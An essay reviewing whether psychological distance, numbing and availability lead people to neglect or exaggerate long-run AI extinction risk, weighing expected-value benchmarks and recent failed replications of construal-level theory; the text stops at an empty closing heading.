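# Psychological distance and judgment about long-run AI risk

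## What psychological distance means and when neglect of a risk is a bias

Psychological distance is how far something feels from oneself, here and now. An illness in the family feels closer than the same illness in a stranger, and next week's exam feels closer than next year's. Writers on artificial intelligence who think people pay too little attention to the largest dangers it might bring have borrowed this idea from social psychology to explain why. They say such dangers feel far away, involve numbers too large to grasp emotionally, and have no identifiable victims.

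This account includes two claims: that people treat dangers differently when they seem distant, and that people ought to worry about such dangers more. Evidence for the first does not establish the second. Calling neglect a bias requires a standard for how much attention the danger deserves. How someone ranks extinction by AI among their concerns is not enough to show bias, since a person can rank it low after careful thought or high because of a film.

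Long-run AI risk here means the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of human control from advanced AI, whenever it may come. Near-term AI harms are those that AI already causes or seems likely to cause soon, such as job loss, discrimination, fraud and harm to children.

### Four kinds of distance

The standard account comes from the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, whose *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) describes four ways in which something can be distant from the self in the here and now. The first is time, so losing control of an AI system in 2060 is more distant than losing control of one next spring. The second is space, so a driverless car killing a pedestrian on another continent is more distant than one doing so at the end of the road. The third is social distance, or how unlike or unconnected to oneself the people involved are. Voice-cloning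 fraud against a stranger is more distant than the same fraud against one's mother. The fourth is likelihood, which Trope and Liberman call hypotheticality. An AI system designing a plague, which people have to imagine, is more distant than a chatbot giving bad medical advice, which is an everyday event.

Construal-level theory adds the claim that people picture a thing more abstractly the more distant it is. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, illustrate this with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, one thinks of well-dressed people and the value of celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, one thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. Their large test of the theory found little sign of this shift. That result counts against the theory but not against the definition of distance, and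 people might still neglect what feels far away for some reason other than abstract thinking.

Long-run AI risk is more distant on some of the four dimensions than on others. It may be close in time, since some experts now expect the relevant systems within years. It is not distant in space, because extinction would happen everywhere. Its social distance is mixed, because the victims would include the reader and the reader's family, but also many people not yet born, who are about as socially remote as people can be.

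The distance is mostly in likelihood, specifically in the lack of any precedent. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. No such event has happened, so they cannot estimate the risk from past frequencies. They instead use near-misses, statistical models, technological trends and other people's published estimates. They treat their AI figures as more speculative than those for nuclear war or engineered pandemics, because human-level AI did not exist when they wrote.

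So the risk may feel far away because it is unprecedented rather than because it is far in the future. People may confuse the two because, according to *The Common Currency of Psychological Distance*, they associate each type of distance with the others and infer that a thing distant in one way is distant in all of them. If so, someone who notices only that nothing like this has ever happened may conclude that it is decades off without considering any argument about timing. "Unprecedented" also differs from "improbable", although the theory groups both under likelihood. On 15 July 1945, nobody had ever set off an atomic bomb, but the scientists at the New Mexico test site had good reason to expect an explosion the next morning.

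### Large numbers, named victims and how psychologists measure effects

Scope insensitivity means valuing a benefit or harm almost the same even when the number affected changes greatly. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 people to imagine themselves as a British minister with up to £100,000 to spend on each of several flood-protection projects. Participants gave an average of £13,175 to save one life at home. They gave £721 per life to a project that would save thirty-two, or about £23,000 in total, which is less than twice the amount for one life.

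The identifiable victim effect is the reported tendency to help a specific, identified person more than unidentified or statistical victims. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* attributes this to emotion, which responds to images and stories but not much to numbers. Writers on AI risk cite the effect because an extinction that has not happened has no victims who can be named or pictured. Large replications have had trouble reproducing the effect.

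Psychologists usually report such findings with an effect size, written d, which is the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their average). The statistician Jacob Cohen proposed calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out that Cohen himself described these thresholds as arbitrary. If scores are bell-shaped and we draw one person at random from each group, the person from the higher-scoring group comes out ahead about 56% of the time when d is 0.2, and about 71% of the time when d is 0.8. Small effects can still matter a great deal. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* gives the example of a programme that reliably lowers suicide rates with a d of only 0.1.

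Published effect sizes also tend to be too high, because journals have long preferred studies that supported their hypotheses. A registered report is a study whose methods reviewers examine and accept before anyone collects the data. Cambridge University Press states in *Registered Reports* that the format is meant to reduce publication bias, since reviewers and editors can no longer reject a paper for a disappointing result. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The data supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt, which could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

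### A benchmark for bias

The standard for judging neglect can be quite simple. The priority of a harm is a product of three factors:

priority = probability of the harm × size of the harm × share of it that extra effort removes

Versions of this are widely used. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* multiplies a problem's scale by its solvability and its neglectedness. It includes neglectedness because the first person to work on a problem usually achieves more than the thousandth.

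In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) models a person dividing income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. At the best division, the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the effectiveness of spending, times the risk, times the value of the life at stake. Jones uses cautious numbers. If everyone spends 1% more on safety, the risk falls by 0.01% of its current level, which makes effectiveness 0.01. The risk is 1%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives 1.8%, so on these numbers a country should spend a little under 2% of its income on the problem. This calculation includes only people who are already alive.

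An example shows which of the factors matters most. Suppose a harm is certain to kill 1,000 people a year for ten years, and a programme would prevent a fifth of those deaths, saving 2,000 lives. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of human extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected toll is 80 million deaths, which is 8,000 times the 10,000 deaths from the certain harm.

An extinction-prevention programme might cost the same as the other one. If it cuts the chance of extinction by a thousandth of its current value, from 1% to 0.999%, it saves 80,000 lives in expectation, 40 times as many as the other programme. If it cuts the chance by a ten-millionth of its current value, it saves 8 lives in expectation, and the money should go to preventing the certain harm. The two programmes break even at a cut of one part in 40,000.

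The probability and size of the catastrophe are the same in both versions, so the ranking depends entirely on how much the effort can achieve. That is also the hardest factor to estimate, because there is no record of extinctions that past programmes averted. Intuition is not much help either, because a thousandth and a ten-millionth both seem negligible, although the first is ten thousand times the second. A person who is insensitive to scope could therefore overrate a nearly useless safety programme as easily as underrate a catastrophe.

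### Good reasons for ranking long-run risk low

A person may neglect a risk only because they think it is very unlikely. In Jones' model, which includes no psychological distance, a lower probability can reduce the best level of spending to zero. His central case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year. If the risk is 0.1% and everything else stays the same, the best policy is to spend nothing, because the safety gained from even the first dollar is worth less than the consumption given up. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2% and varying the other assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in 33% of the runs.

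Published estimates do not settle the probability. Shulman and Thornley concede that machine-learning researchers' answers in one earlier survey shifted implausibly with small changes in question wording. That is a fair reason to distrust a high estimate, but not a reason to assume the probability is zero.

Someone else may accept the probability but doubt that much can be done. In Jones' central case, if money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the best policy is again to spend nothing. A subtler objection is that the risk can be reduced, but work already under way will reduce it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs this argument as follows. AI can threaten human existence only through human frailties, so reducing those frailties reduces the threat. Society has reason to reduce them anyway, and fields such as technology ethics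 already try to. So there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

The paper presents its last step as open to debate. By the benchmark, the conclusion depends on how much risk remains after general work and how much of that remainder special effort could remove. We can't work out either amount just from knowing that general work reduces the risk somewhat. The conclusion follows if the remaining risk is one in ten million, but it may well not if the remaining risk is one in a thousand. Still, anyone who accepts the argument has a reason for giving long-run risk little separate effort that doesn't depend on psychological distance.

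How much priority extinction risk deserves also depends partly on ethical views. Some of the best-known arguments for reducing it rest on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley observe that many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Rejecting it is a respectable ethical position, not a sign of short-sightedness. But Shulman and Thornley think governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if only the interests of the 8 billion people alive now count. In Jones's central case, recommended spending rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5% when he adds one future generation the size of the present population, so leaving that generation out roughly halves the priority.

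Discounting for uncertainty can mean two things. One is reducing the weight of future welfare for each year of delay, as Jones does by multiplying it by 0.99 per year. A harm ten years away then keeps about 90% of its weight and a harm a century away about 37%, so the discount matters a good deal for a remote danger and very little for one that might arrive in the 2030s. The other is lowering an estimate because the evidence for it is thin. This is reasonable if done only once, but someone who lowers the probability for this reason and then discounts the whole risk for the same reason has counted one doubt twice.

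### What would show a bias

A low ranking of long-run AI risk does not by itself show bias. People who rank it below job loss or fraud in a poll may be biased, or they may believe that nothing useful can be done about it.

Comparing people's rankings with their own beliefs would give better evidence. A researcher could ask each person how probable extinction is, how much of the risk a given programme would remove, and how much weight they give future people, then check whether their ranking is consistent with their answers. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 5%, thinks a programme would cut it by a tenth, and cares equally about everyone alive. By those figures, the programme saves 40 million lives in expectation. If the same person prefers an equally costly programme that saves 2,000 lives, and can give no further reason, their choice depends on something other than their stated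 beliefs.

An experiment could also change how far away a risk feels without changing the facts. *The As-If Machine* (2026) comes close to this with two long-term policy risks unrelated to AI. People who worked with a generative AI on a personalised simulation of the risk felt closer to it than people who wrote about an unrelated topic, by 0.80 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.90 in the other. Making a risk feel closer can evidently shift policy attitudes by very different amounts. Compared with the same control group, attitudes shifted by 0.67 standard deviations for satellite cybersecurity and by 0.10, too small to distinguish from chance, for science funding.

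Even the larger shift would not prove bias. A vivid simulation may persuade people that an event is more probable, or that a policy would work better, than they had thought, and it is reasonable to change one's priorities on those grounds. To show bias, the experimenter would have to measure those beliefs and find them unchanged. The experimenter would also have to determine whether the people who felt the danger was near were overrating it or the people who felt it was far away were underrating it, by comparing how well each group's priorities fit its own estimates.

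## Theoretical arguments that distance leads people to neglect or exaggerate AI risk

The argument that people neglect long-run AI risk because it feels far away goes like this:

1. Long-run AI risk feels distant to most people.
2. People think about distant things abstractly.
3. Harms that people think about abstractly stir little feeling.
4. People give priority to dangers that stir strong feeling.
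5. So people give long-run AI risk low priority.

The four premises are all empirical, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true. The conclusion is also empirical because it describes how people rank the risk, not how they should rank it.

The claim about abstract thinking comes from construal-level theory, and Calderon and colleagues' large test did little to support it. The claims about feeling come mainly from research on why people fail to respond to mass deaths.

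### Large numbers and weak feelings

In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), a paper about genocide rather than AI, the psychologist Paul Slovic tries to explain why people who would go to great lengths to rescue one stranger do nothing while hundreds of thousands are murdered. He argues that attention and mental images produce feelings, and that feelings move people to help. A death toll gives people nothing to picture, so they understand the number without feeling much, which Slovic calls psychic numbing. He thinks quick emotional reactions evolved to protect people and their small groups from visible, immediate dangers, not to help them respond to mass murder far away.

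Slovic's examples suggest that distance may matter less than images do. People around the world sent aid to victims of the December 2004 tsunami in South Asia, most of them distant strangers. That year the American network ABC gave the genocide in Darfur 18 minutes of its nightly news, NBC gave it five and CBS three. Darfur is closer to New York than Sumatra is, but viewers had seen the tsunami and very little of Darfur. If that explains the difference in response, the argument for neglect does not need the premise about abstract thinking. People may feel little about an AI catastrophe, however near it is, because nobody has pictures of one.

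Slovic also argues that people become less sensitive to each additional death as the total rises, much as they barely notice one more candle in a bright room. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, describes this as a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold increase in deaths adds the same amount of feeling. (Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the earliest and best-known writers on the dangers of advanced AI.)

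Suppose that ten deaths score 1 on such a scale, a hundred deaths score 2, and so on. A harm that is certain to kill 10,000 people scores 4, and the death of all 8 billion people scores 9.9. If people's feeling also shrinks in proportion to the probability, a 1% chance of extinction scores only 0.1, a fortieth of the score for the certain harm, although the expected death toll is 8,000 times as high.

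This result depends on people taking the probability into account. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, argues that strong feelings about a bad outcome tend to stop people from considering how likely it is. Someone who ignored the probability would score extinction at 9.9 whether its chance was 1% or one in ten billion. At one in ten billion, the expected toll is less than one death, so this person would be exaggerating the danger. Numbing can therefore accompany either neglect or exaggeration, depending on whether people take the probability into account.

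In a later, more pessimistic version of the idea, feeling falls as victims are added. In the four studies in *Compassion Fade*, people's feelings about charitable causes were strongest for a single person in danger and began to weaken when there were two. If this version is right, extinction could feel less bad than one child's illness, whereas on a logarithmic scale it would still feel worse than any smaller disaster. Slovic concedes that his account needs more testing, particularly of how images, feelings and sensitivity to numbers are related.

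### Events that nobody remembers

Another explanation for neglect is the availability heuristic, which doesn't depend on distance or abstraction. People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Asked whether more English words start with R or have R as their third letter, most people wrongly choose the first, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. The same heuristic affects judgments of danger. In one study that Yudkowsky cites, people's errors in estimating how often various things cause death correlated strongly with how selectively two newspapers reported deaths (.85 and .89).

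People who live on flood plains tend to treat the floods they remember as the worst that can happen. Many refuse flood insurance even when it costs far less than it is worth. Dams can raise the average yearly damage because they prevent the frequent small floods, so people take fewer precautions and the rare large floods do much more harm. By the same reasoning, people who know AI through wrong answers and online scams may assume it can't do anything worse to them.

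Human extinction is the extreme case of a risk with no remembered examples, because anyone able to judge it belongs to a species that has survived so far. People would have no examples whether the risk had been high or low, so having none is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. Yudkowsky concludes only that people may tend to underestimate such risks.

In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), Jonathan Wiener, another legal scholar, focuses on lack of experience. Societies can learn from experience to stop overusing a shared resource, such as a fishery, but they have no such experience of rare global catastrophes. Wiener gives three causes of neglect: people cannot recall examples, large death tolls numb them, and the law fails to deter those who create the risk. Overcoming the first two would not fix the third. A company that expects lawsuits over a defect has a reason to fix it, but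 nobody can sue after human extinction. Wiener also holds that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, which makes sense if experts rely on models and the public relies on memory.

Other people's calm is one of several other mechanisms Yudkowsky discusses. In an experiment by Latané and Darley, smoke came into a room from under a door. Of the people who were alone, 75% left to report it, but only 10% did so when two other people, secretly working with the experimenters, ignored it. If neglect of AI risk works like this, concern should spread quickly once respected people show alarm, even if the danger feels no closer.

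People also tend to merge a technology's risks and benefits into one good or bad impression, so that hearing about its benefits makes it seem safer. Yudkowsky recalls that he once expected the largest benefits of all from AI and felt no anxiety about it. After working through the details, he still expected about the same benefits, but now thought the most powerful technologies carried the most difficult risks. The same tendency may lead people who dislike AI to overrate its dangers.

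Yudkowsky suspects that the phrase "human extinction" makes people think of myths and novels. He has seen people calmly discuss extinction who would be horrified by a plan to destroy Paris or by their child's cancer diagnosis. He offers this as an anecdote, and in 2008 he knew of no experiments specifically on how people think about existential risks.

He also warns against using any of this to win arguments. People can make almost any idea they dislike look like the product of some bias, and showing that an opponent is biased does not show that the opponent is wrong. The warning applies equally to people who think the public is too calm about AI and people who think it is too frightened.

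### Reasons to expect exaggeration

The economist Robin Hanson also starts from the premise that people think abstractly about distant things, but he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. His essay *Abstract/Distant Future Bias* (2008), part of his long debate with Yudkowsky about AI, draws on Liberman and Trope's review of experiments. According to the review, people thinking about distant events rely more on general trends, feel more confident in their theories, pay less attention to whether a plan is practical, and see members of other groups as having fixed, uniform traits.

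Hanson argues that people who think about the future in this way will readily expect a global conflict with a united, alien enemy and make overconfident plans to fight it. He says they will overlook the possibility of trillions of varied future creatures who are not so different from us and mostly get along. He adds that being biased towards a belief does not make the belief false.

Hanson's essay *The Future Seems Shiny* (2010) applies this to robots, which people readily imagine at war with humans. It also says that people have weaker emotions about distant things, so even human extinction may not seem to matter much. These two predictions are compatible if one is about belief and the other about feeling, since a person can think a robot war is likely without worrying about it. But if a survey only asks how "concerned" people are, his theory would fit either a high or a low result.

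Far thinking might also explain overconfidence among experts on either side of the debate over AI timelines, but it can't be used to determine which side has the dates wrong. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that people give overconfident estimates about abstract, faraway things, and that their AI timelines change when someone rephrases the question. In his view, people who think seriously about the future give AI risk far too much of their attention. *Overconfident Pessimism* applies the same psychology to scientists who are sure that AI is a long way off. It argues that AI feels distant to them because it feels abstract, when their ignorance should make them less sure in both directions.

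Films and stories could inflate fear more directly, by providing examples that real life lacks. Hanson observes in Overcoming Bias' *Here Not Be Dragons* that storytellers want events that are extreme but not clearly impossible. They once set such stories in faraway lands, but too many people now know what those lands are like, so they use the future instead. Yudkowsky complains that journalists mention the *Terminator* films as if they were a historical case that might recur.

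Detail can also make a story more convincing when it should make it less so. In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes, business students due to visit Bangkok said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. One group would pay an average of $17.19 to cover the flight home, while another would pay an average of only $7.44 to cover the entire trip, including that flight. Similarly, a detailed story of an AI takeover may seem likelier than the general claim that AI could cause a disaster, even though the general claim is at least as likely. Detail can also make reassurance too convincing. An elaborate account of why AI will stay under control may sound plausible, partly because the world usually gets saved in films, even though every part of the account has to be true.

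By 2023, Hanson was attributing fear of AI to its nearness. In Overcoming Bias' *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he writes that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes it in plausible detail, and that they suddenly glimpsed it through language models such as ChatGPT. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), he says that fear of change grows when people do not know what future AIs will be like. Both could be true if people learned from ChatGPT that their lives would change, but not how. But if both detail and ignorance can raise fear, it is hard to say what would lower it.

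A reader replied to the first essay that they and many of their friends generally welcome new technologies and fear only superhuman AI. That suggests a way to test whether fear of AI is mostly fear of change. If it is, the people most afraid of AI should also be unusually wary of technologies like genetic engineering and nuclear power.

### How much evidence a possible catastrophe needs

Strong concern about an unlikely danger is not always an exaggeration. The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before we can safely ignore it. He mainly criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because AI poses risks today.

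Price compares courts with emergency rooms. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution and let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent people, while emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Wrongly dismissing a real extinction risk would be far worse than missing a heart attack, so Price puts a very heavy burden of proof on anyone who wants to dismiss the risk. He uses commercial aviation as a rough guide to acceptable risk. It has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one accident per 10 million flights, and he thinks the acceptable risk for a technology that threatens the species should be no higher.

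The best objection is known as Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the money. If tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are large enough, anyone could block almost anything by alleging a big enough disaster. The principle could also support opposite policies, since someone else could allege that humanity will die in a plague without advanced AI. Yudkowsky raises the related worry that scientists would stop suggesting extinction risks if a suggestion alone could shut down a project.

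Price accepts that the objection is reasonable but says it does not apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good reply, but it makes his argument depend more on those estimates than on the low bar. Nobody needs a special principle to take a chance of several per cent seriously, and the objection would still apply if the chance were one in a billion. Price admits that such probabilities are often imprecise and contested, but points out that people managing risks usually have nothing better. His principle is also more useful for deciding what to investigate than how much to spend, since spending should depend on how much of the risk the money would remove.

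### Predictions that evidence could check

Sunstein and Zeckhauser point out in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that the availability heuristic can lead people to take excessive precautions when examples come easily to mind, and too few when they don't. This explains neglect or exaggeration only if researchers can tell which examples are available without inferring it from how worried people are. They could count news stories about AI accidents, or ask people to list the accidents they remember, and then test whether the results predict worry. If they instead assume that worried people have examples in mind and calm people don't, the theory fits every result. Hanson's theory has the same problem unless it specifies whether distance should change people's beliefs, their feelings or both.

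The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman notes that many scholars attribute Americans' puzzling priorities to voters misjudging how large different risks are. Unavailability would cause this kind of mistake by making extinction seem less likely than it is. Numbing would not require a misjudgment, because people could estimate the risk correctly and still feel little about it.

The arguments lead to different expectations about the public, experts and funders:

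| Argument | The public | Experts | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction and numbing | Accept that extinction is possible but rank it low; care more when they can picture it | Feel less concern than their own estimates justify | Prefer causes with victims they can picture |
| Unavailability | Give extinction a low probability until a serious accident happens | Worry more than the public | Pay after disasters, seldom before |
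| Hanson's far thinking | Expect a war with robots but stay calm about it | Give overconfident forecasts that change with the wording | Back sweeping plans without checking whether they are practical |
| Films and vivid stories | Fear the disasters they have seen in films more than equally likely ones they have not | Show the same pattern more weakly, because they know more real cases | Pay to prevent specific, dramatic scenarios and neglect general preparedness |
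| Price's low bar, if people follow it | Support precautions even if they think disaster unlikely | Keep investigating until they can rule the danger out with great confidence | Pay for research even at low probabilities |

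## Experiments on whether distance makes thinking more abstract

Psychologists have published hundreds of experiments on construal-level theory, and most of the early ones seemed to support its claim that people think more abstractly about distant things. Two much larger projects have since found effects close to zero.

### How psychologists test the theory

The theory makes sense because someone planning for a distant time or place knows few of the details, so it helps to think in terms that will still apply when the details change. *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of asking someone to play some music, which works almost anywhere, while asking them to play a CD works only where people still have CDs.

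The usual test is the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that lists up to 25 everyday actions and describes each in two ways, by how a person does it and by why. For example, locking a door is described as either "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". The experimenter asks some people to imagine the actions as near and others to imagine them as distant, then counts how many "why" descriptions each person chooses, with a higher count indicating more abstract thinking.

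Liberman and Trope (1998) reported the first test in *The Role of Feasibility and Desirability Considerations in Near and Distant Future Decisions*. They asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 actions either tomorrow or next year. The people imagining next year chose more "why" descriptions of the actions, with an effect size of 0.92. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the next-year group would choose more "why" descriptions than one from the tomorrow group about 74% of the time.

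Fujita and colleagues extended the test to physical distance in 2006, in *Spatial Distance and Mental Construal of Social Events*. They asked 68 students in New York to imagine having moved into a new apartment, either just under 3 miles away or over 3,000 miles away near Los Angeles. The students then chose descriptions for 13 actions they might do there. Those who imagined the Los Angeles apartment chose more "why" descriptions, with an effect size of 0.55. In a second experiment, students watched a video and described it in more abstract language if they believed it came from Florence rather than Manhattan.

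Samples this small give very imprecise estimates, so the true effects could have been barely noticeable or very large. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.18 to 1.66 for the study of time and from 0.06 to 1.03 for the study of space.

### Publication bias in the early research

Soderberg and colleagues combined 125 studies of how distance affects abstraction and found an average effect of 0.475. They also found signs that studies with weak results were missing, possibly because researchers had not published them. A standard correction filled in 39 "missing" results and reduced the average to 0.30. They still defended 0.475 as a reasonable estimate, pointing out that real differences between studies can look like publication bias and that unreliable questionnaires make true effects look smaller than they are. They also found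 that independent researchers got effects about as large as those found by people who had worked in Trope's or Liberman's laboratories.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack was much less charitable. In *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (Replication Index, 2022), he analysed 3,970 statistical results from 200 articles and estimated that only 14% of all the tests behind this literature, published or not, would have given a significant result. He calculated that up to 31% of the significant results in print could be false positives, though the uncertainty around that figure extended to 67%. His sample included many tests that had nothing to do with the theory, so these figures are only a rough guide to tests of the theory's own predictions. He also predicted that a large replication project, then still being planned, would find effects below 0.2.

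Maier and colleagues later reanalysed the data from the 2015 review with a newer correction for publication bias and estimated an average effect near zero. Schimmack argues in Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* that this method can pull real effects towards zero, so the estimate may be too low.

Different corrections to much the same data gave estimates ranging from 0.30 to about zero. Each correction depends on assumptions about unpublished studies, so more statistical work on the old experiments was unlikely to settle the question.

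### The multilab study

Calderon and colleagues collected new data instead, in a registered report whose final version appeared in April 2026. Seventy-eight laboratories in 27 countries and regions tested 11,775 participants, whose average age was about 22. Each participant took part in one of four experiments, one for each kind of distance.

The experiments on time and space followed the originals closely, with local cities replacing New York and Los Angeles. Participants in Gothenburg, for example, imagined an apartment either just outside the city or over 1,200 km away in Kiruna. The team found no suitable originals for the other two distances, so it adapted the same design. For social distance, participants imagined someone else doing the actions, either a person of their own gender and about their own age with similar interests, or a person of another gender and generation with whom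 they had little in common. For likelihood, they imagined helping a friend move house, which would happen only if the friend got a job. The friend put the chance of getting the job at either 95% or 5%.

In the table, a positive effect means that people thought more abstractly about the distant version, as the theory predicts.

| Kind of distance | Near version | Distant version | Original effect (d) | New effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
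|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow | Next year | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Space | Home city | Faraway city in the same country | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Likelihood | 95% chance | 5% chance | No direct original | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |
| Social | Similar person | Dissimilar person | No direct original | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |

The effect of 0.08 for time is tiny. People imagining tomorrow chose an average of 9.09 "why" descriptions out of 19, and people imagining next year chose 9.41, a difference equivalent to one person in three changing a single answer. A randomly chosen person from the next-year group would score higher on this count than one from the tomorrow group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Calderon and colleagues calculate that a new experiment would need 4,927 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect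 this small. The median experiment in the earlier literature had 70 participants.

Even this small effect was inconsistent across actions. When imagining next year, people chose the "why" description clearly more often for five of the 19 actions and clearly less often for another five. A general tendency to think abstractly about the future should have moved most answers in the same direction.

The new result for time is hard to reconcile with the original because their confidence intervals do not overlap. The intervals for space overlap between 0.06 and 0.11, so the original study of space may have detected a real effect but greatly overestimated its size.

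A flaw in the questionnaire probably explains the social result, in which people described the more distant person's actions less abstractly, contrary to the theory. When the team asked other people to rate the answer options, they found the "why" descriptions more pleasant on average, by about 0.75 standard deviations. Participants seem to have given the kinder description to the person who resembled them. Once the team controlled for pleasantness, the effect was 0.006, which supports neither the theory nor its opposite. The same adjustment raised the effect of time to 0.12, the theory's best result in the project.

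### An audit of 20 studies

The *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a conference in Budapest, repeated 20 published studies drawn at random, each with 2.5 times as many participants as the original, 6,513 in total. The random draw avoids a possible problem with the work of Calderon and colleagues, who repeated only two published experiments and might have picked weak ones. Nineteen of the audit's 20 studies failed to replicate. The average correlation was below 0.10, which corresponds to a d of about 0.2 or less.

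The auditors concluded that if the effects exist, the original studies were too small to detect them. A small effect is still possible, but this removes most of the reason to believe in a large one. One success in 20 is also weak evidence, because when many studies test a nonexistent effect, a few will usually succeed by luck.

### The reply to the multilab study

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary in the same journal, argues that the multilab study fell short of normal research standards. It criticizes the study for inattentive participants, participants answering in a non-native language, poor translations, and manipulations of distance that were confusing, weak or confounded with pleasantness. Calderon and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their report includes analyses relevant to most of these points.

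Some participants were inattentive, but inattention is unlikely to explain the small effect of time. About 17% of participants overall, and 21.5% in the experiment on time, could not correctly say which distance they had just imagined. With those people removed, the effect of time was still only 0.08. Some inattentive people may have passed the check, but an implausible number would have had to. If inattentive people show no effect and everyone else shows the original effect of 0.92, about 91% of the sample must have been inattentive to bring the average down to 0.08. Effects were also no larger among participants who came into a laboratory, about two-thirds of the total, than among those who took part online.

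The team had independent translators put each version back into English to check it, and found no sign that the effects varied across 15 languages or 27 countries and regions. Bad translations should have produced different results in different languages, so this is decent evidence against translation as the main explanation. It is weaker evidence about non-native speakers, who may be in every country's sample, including those from English-speaking countries.

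The critics have a stronger case against the manipulations. To check that these worked, Calderon and colleagues showed each participant the near or distant wording from an experiment they had not taken part in, and asked how distant it felt. The differences were large, from 0.98 for time to 1.98 for likelihood. But this mainly shows that people think next year is further away than tomorrow. Participants in the actual experiments may not have had next year in mind while answering 19 questions about things like painting rooms and locking doors. The commentary makes a similar objection, that the checks did not test the actual manipulations.

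Still, the experiments on time and space used nearly the same wording as the originals. If that wording is too weak to make people feel distance, it was also too weak in 1998 and 2006, which makes the original results hard to explain. Effects were also no larger in laboratories where the check showed a stronger difference in felt distance.

The critics are right about pleasantness in the social experiment, and Calderon and colleagues agree that it misled them. Correcting for pleasantness removes a result that contradicted the theory but doesn't produce one that supports it.

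The commentary also reports evidence that distance in time makes thinking more abstract, both from a reanalysis of some of the multilab data and from a new study. Calderon and colleagues found such an effect in the multilab study too, so the disagreement is about whether it is large enough to matter.

The most useful evidence comes from *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, an experiment by Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood that meets several of the critics' demands. They had students in a laboratory select the exact date one day or one year ahead, then spend a full minute imagining their life then. They excluded students who chose the wrong date or later misremembered it, following rules they had registered in advance. Among the remaining 485 students, those imagining next year chose an average of 13.88 "why" descriptions out of 25, compared with 12.60 for those imagining tomorrow,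 an effect size of 0.28.

A more absorbing procedure may produce a larger effect, though still less than a third of the original. The confidence interval in the study by Sánchez and colleagues runs from 0.10 to 0.46, which overlaps with the multilab interval between about 0.10 and 0.16. One small effect in that range would fit both studies, as well as the multilab figure of 0.12 after the correction for pleasantness. But Sánchez and colleagues also list an unpublished 2009 experiment with 897 people, nearly twice as many as their own, which found an effect of −0.18, opposite to the predicted direction.

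Another open question is whether the questionnaire measures abstraction well. *Validating Measures of Mental Abstraction* tested seven common measures, including this one. In the pretests that Calderon and colleagues describe, asking people directly to think abstractly or concretely changed their scores on the questionnaire by 1.42 standard deviations, so it can clearly detect a change in abstraction. The four other measures they tried to validate for use on a computer did not work as intended, which casts doubt on earlier studies that relied on them. But the questionnaire covers only the difference between why and how. The theory also predicts, among other things, that people sort distant things into broader categories, and the multilab study did not test that.

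A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also points to limits in design and measurement, and urges psychologists to revise theories as evidence accumulates instead of accepting or rejecting them outright. This is reasonable, but a revised theory would have to specify when distance has a substantial effect on abstraction. Until it does, the best estimate is that time has a small effect and the other three distances have effects close to zero.

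### What follows for judgments about AI

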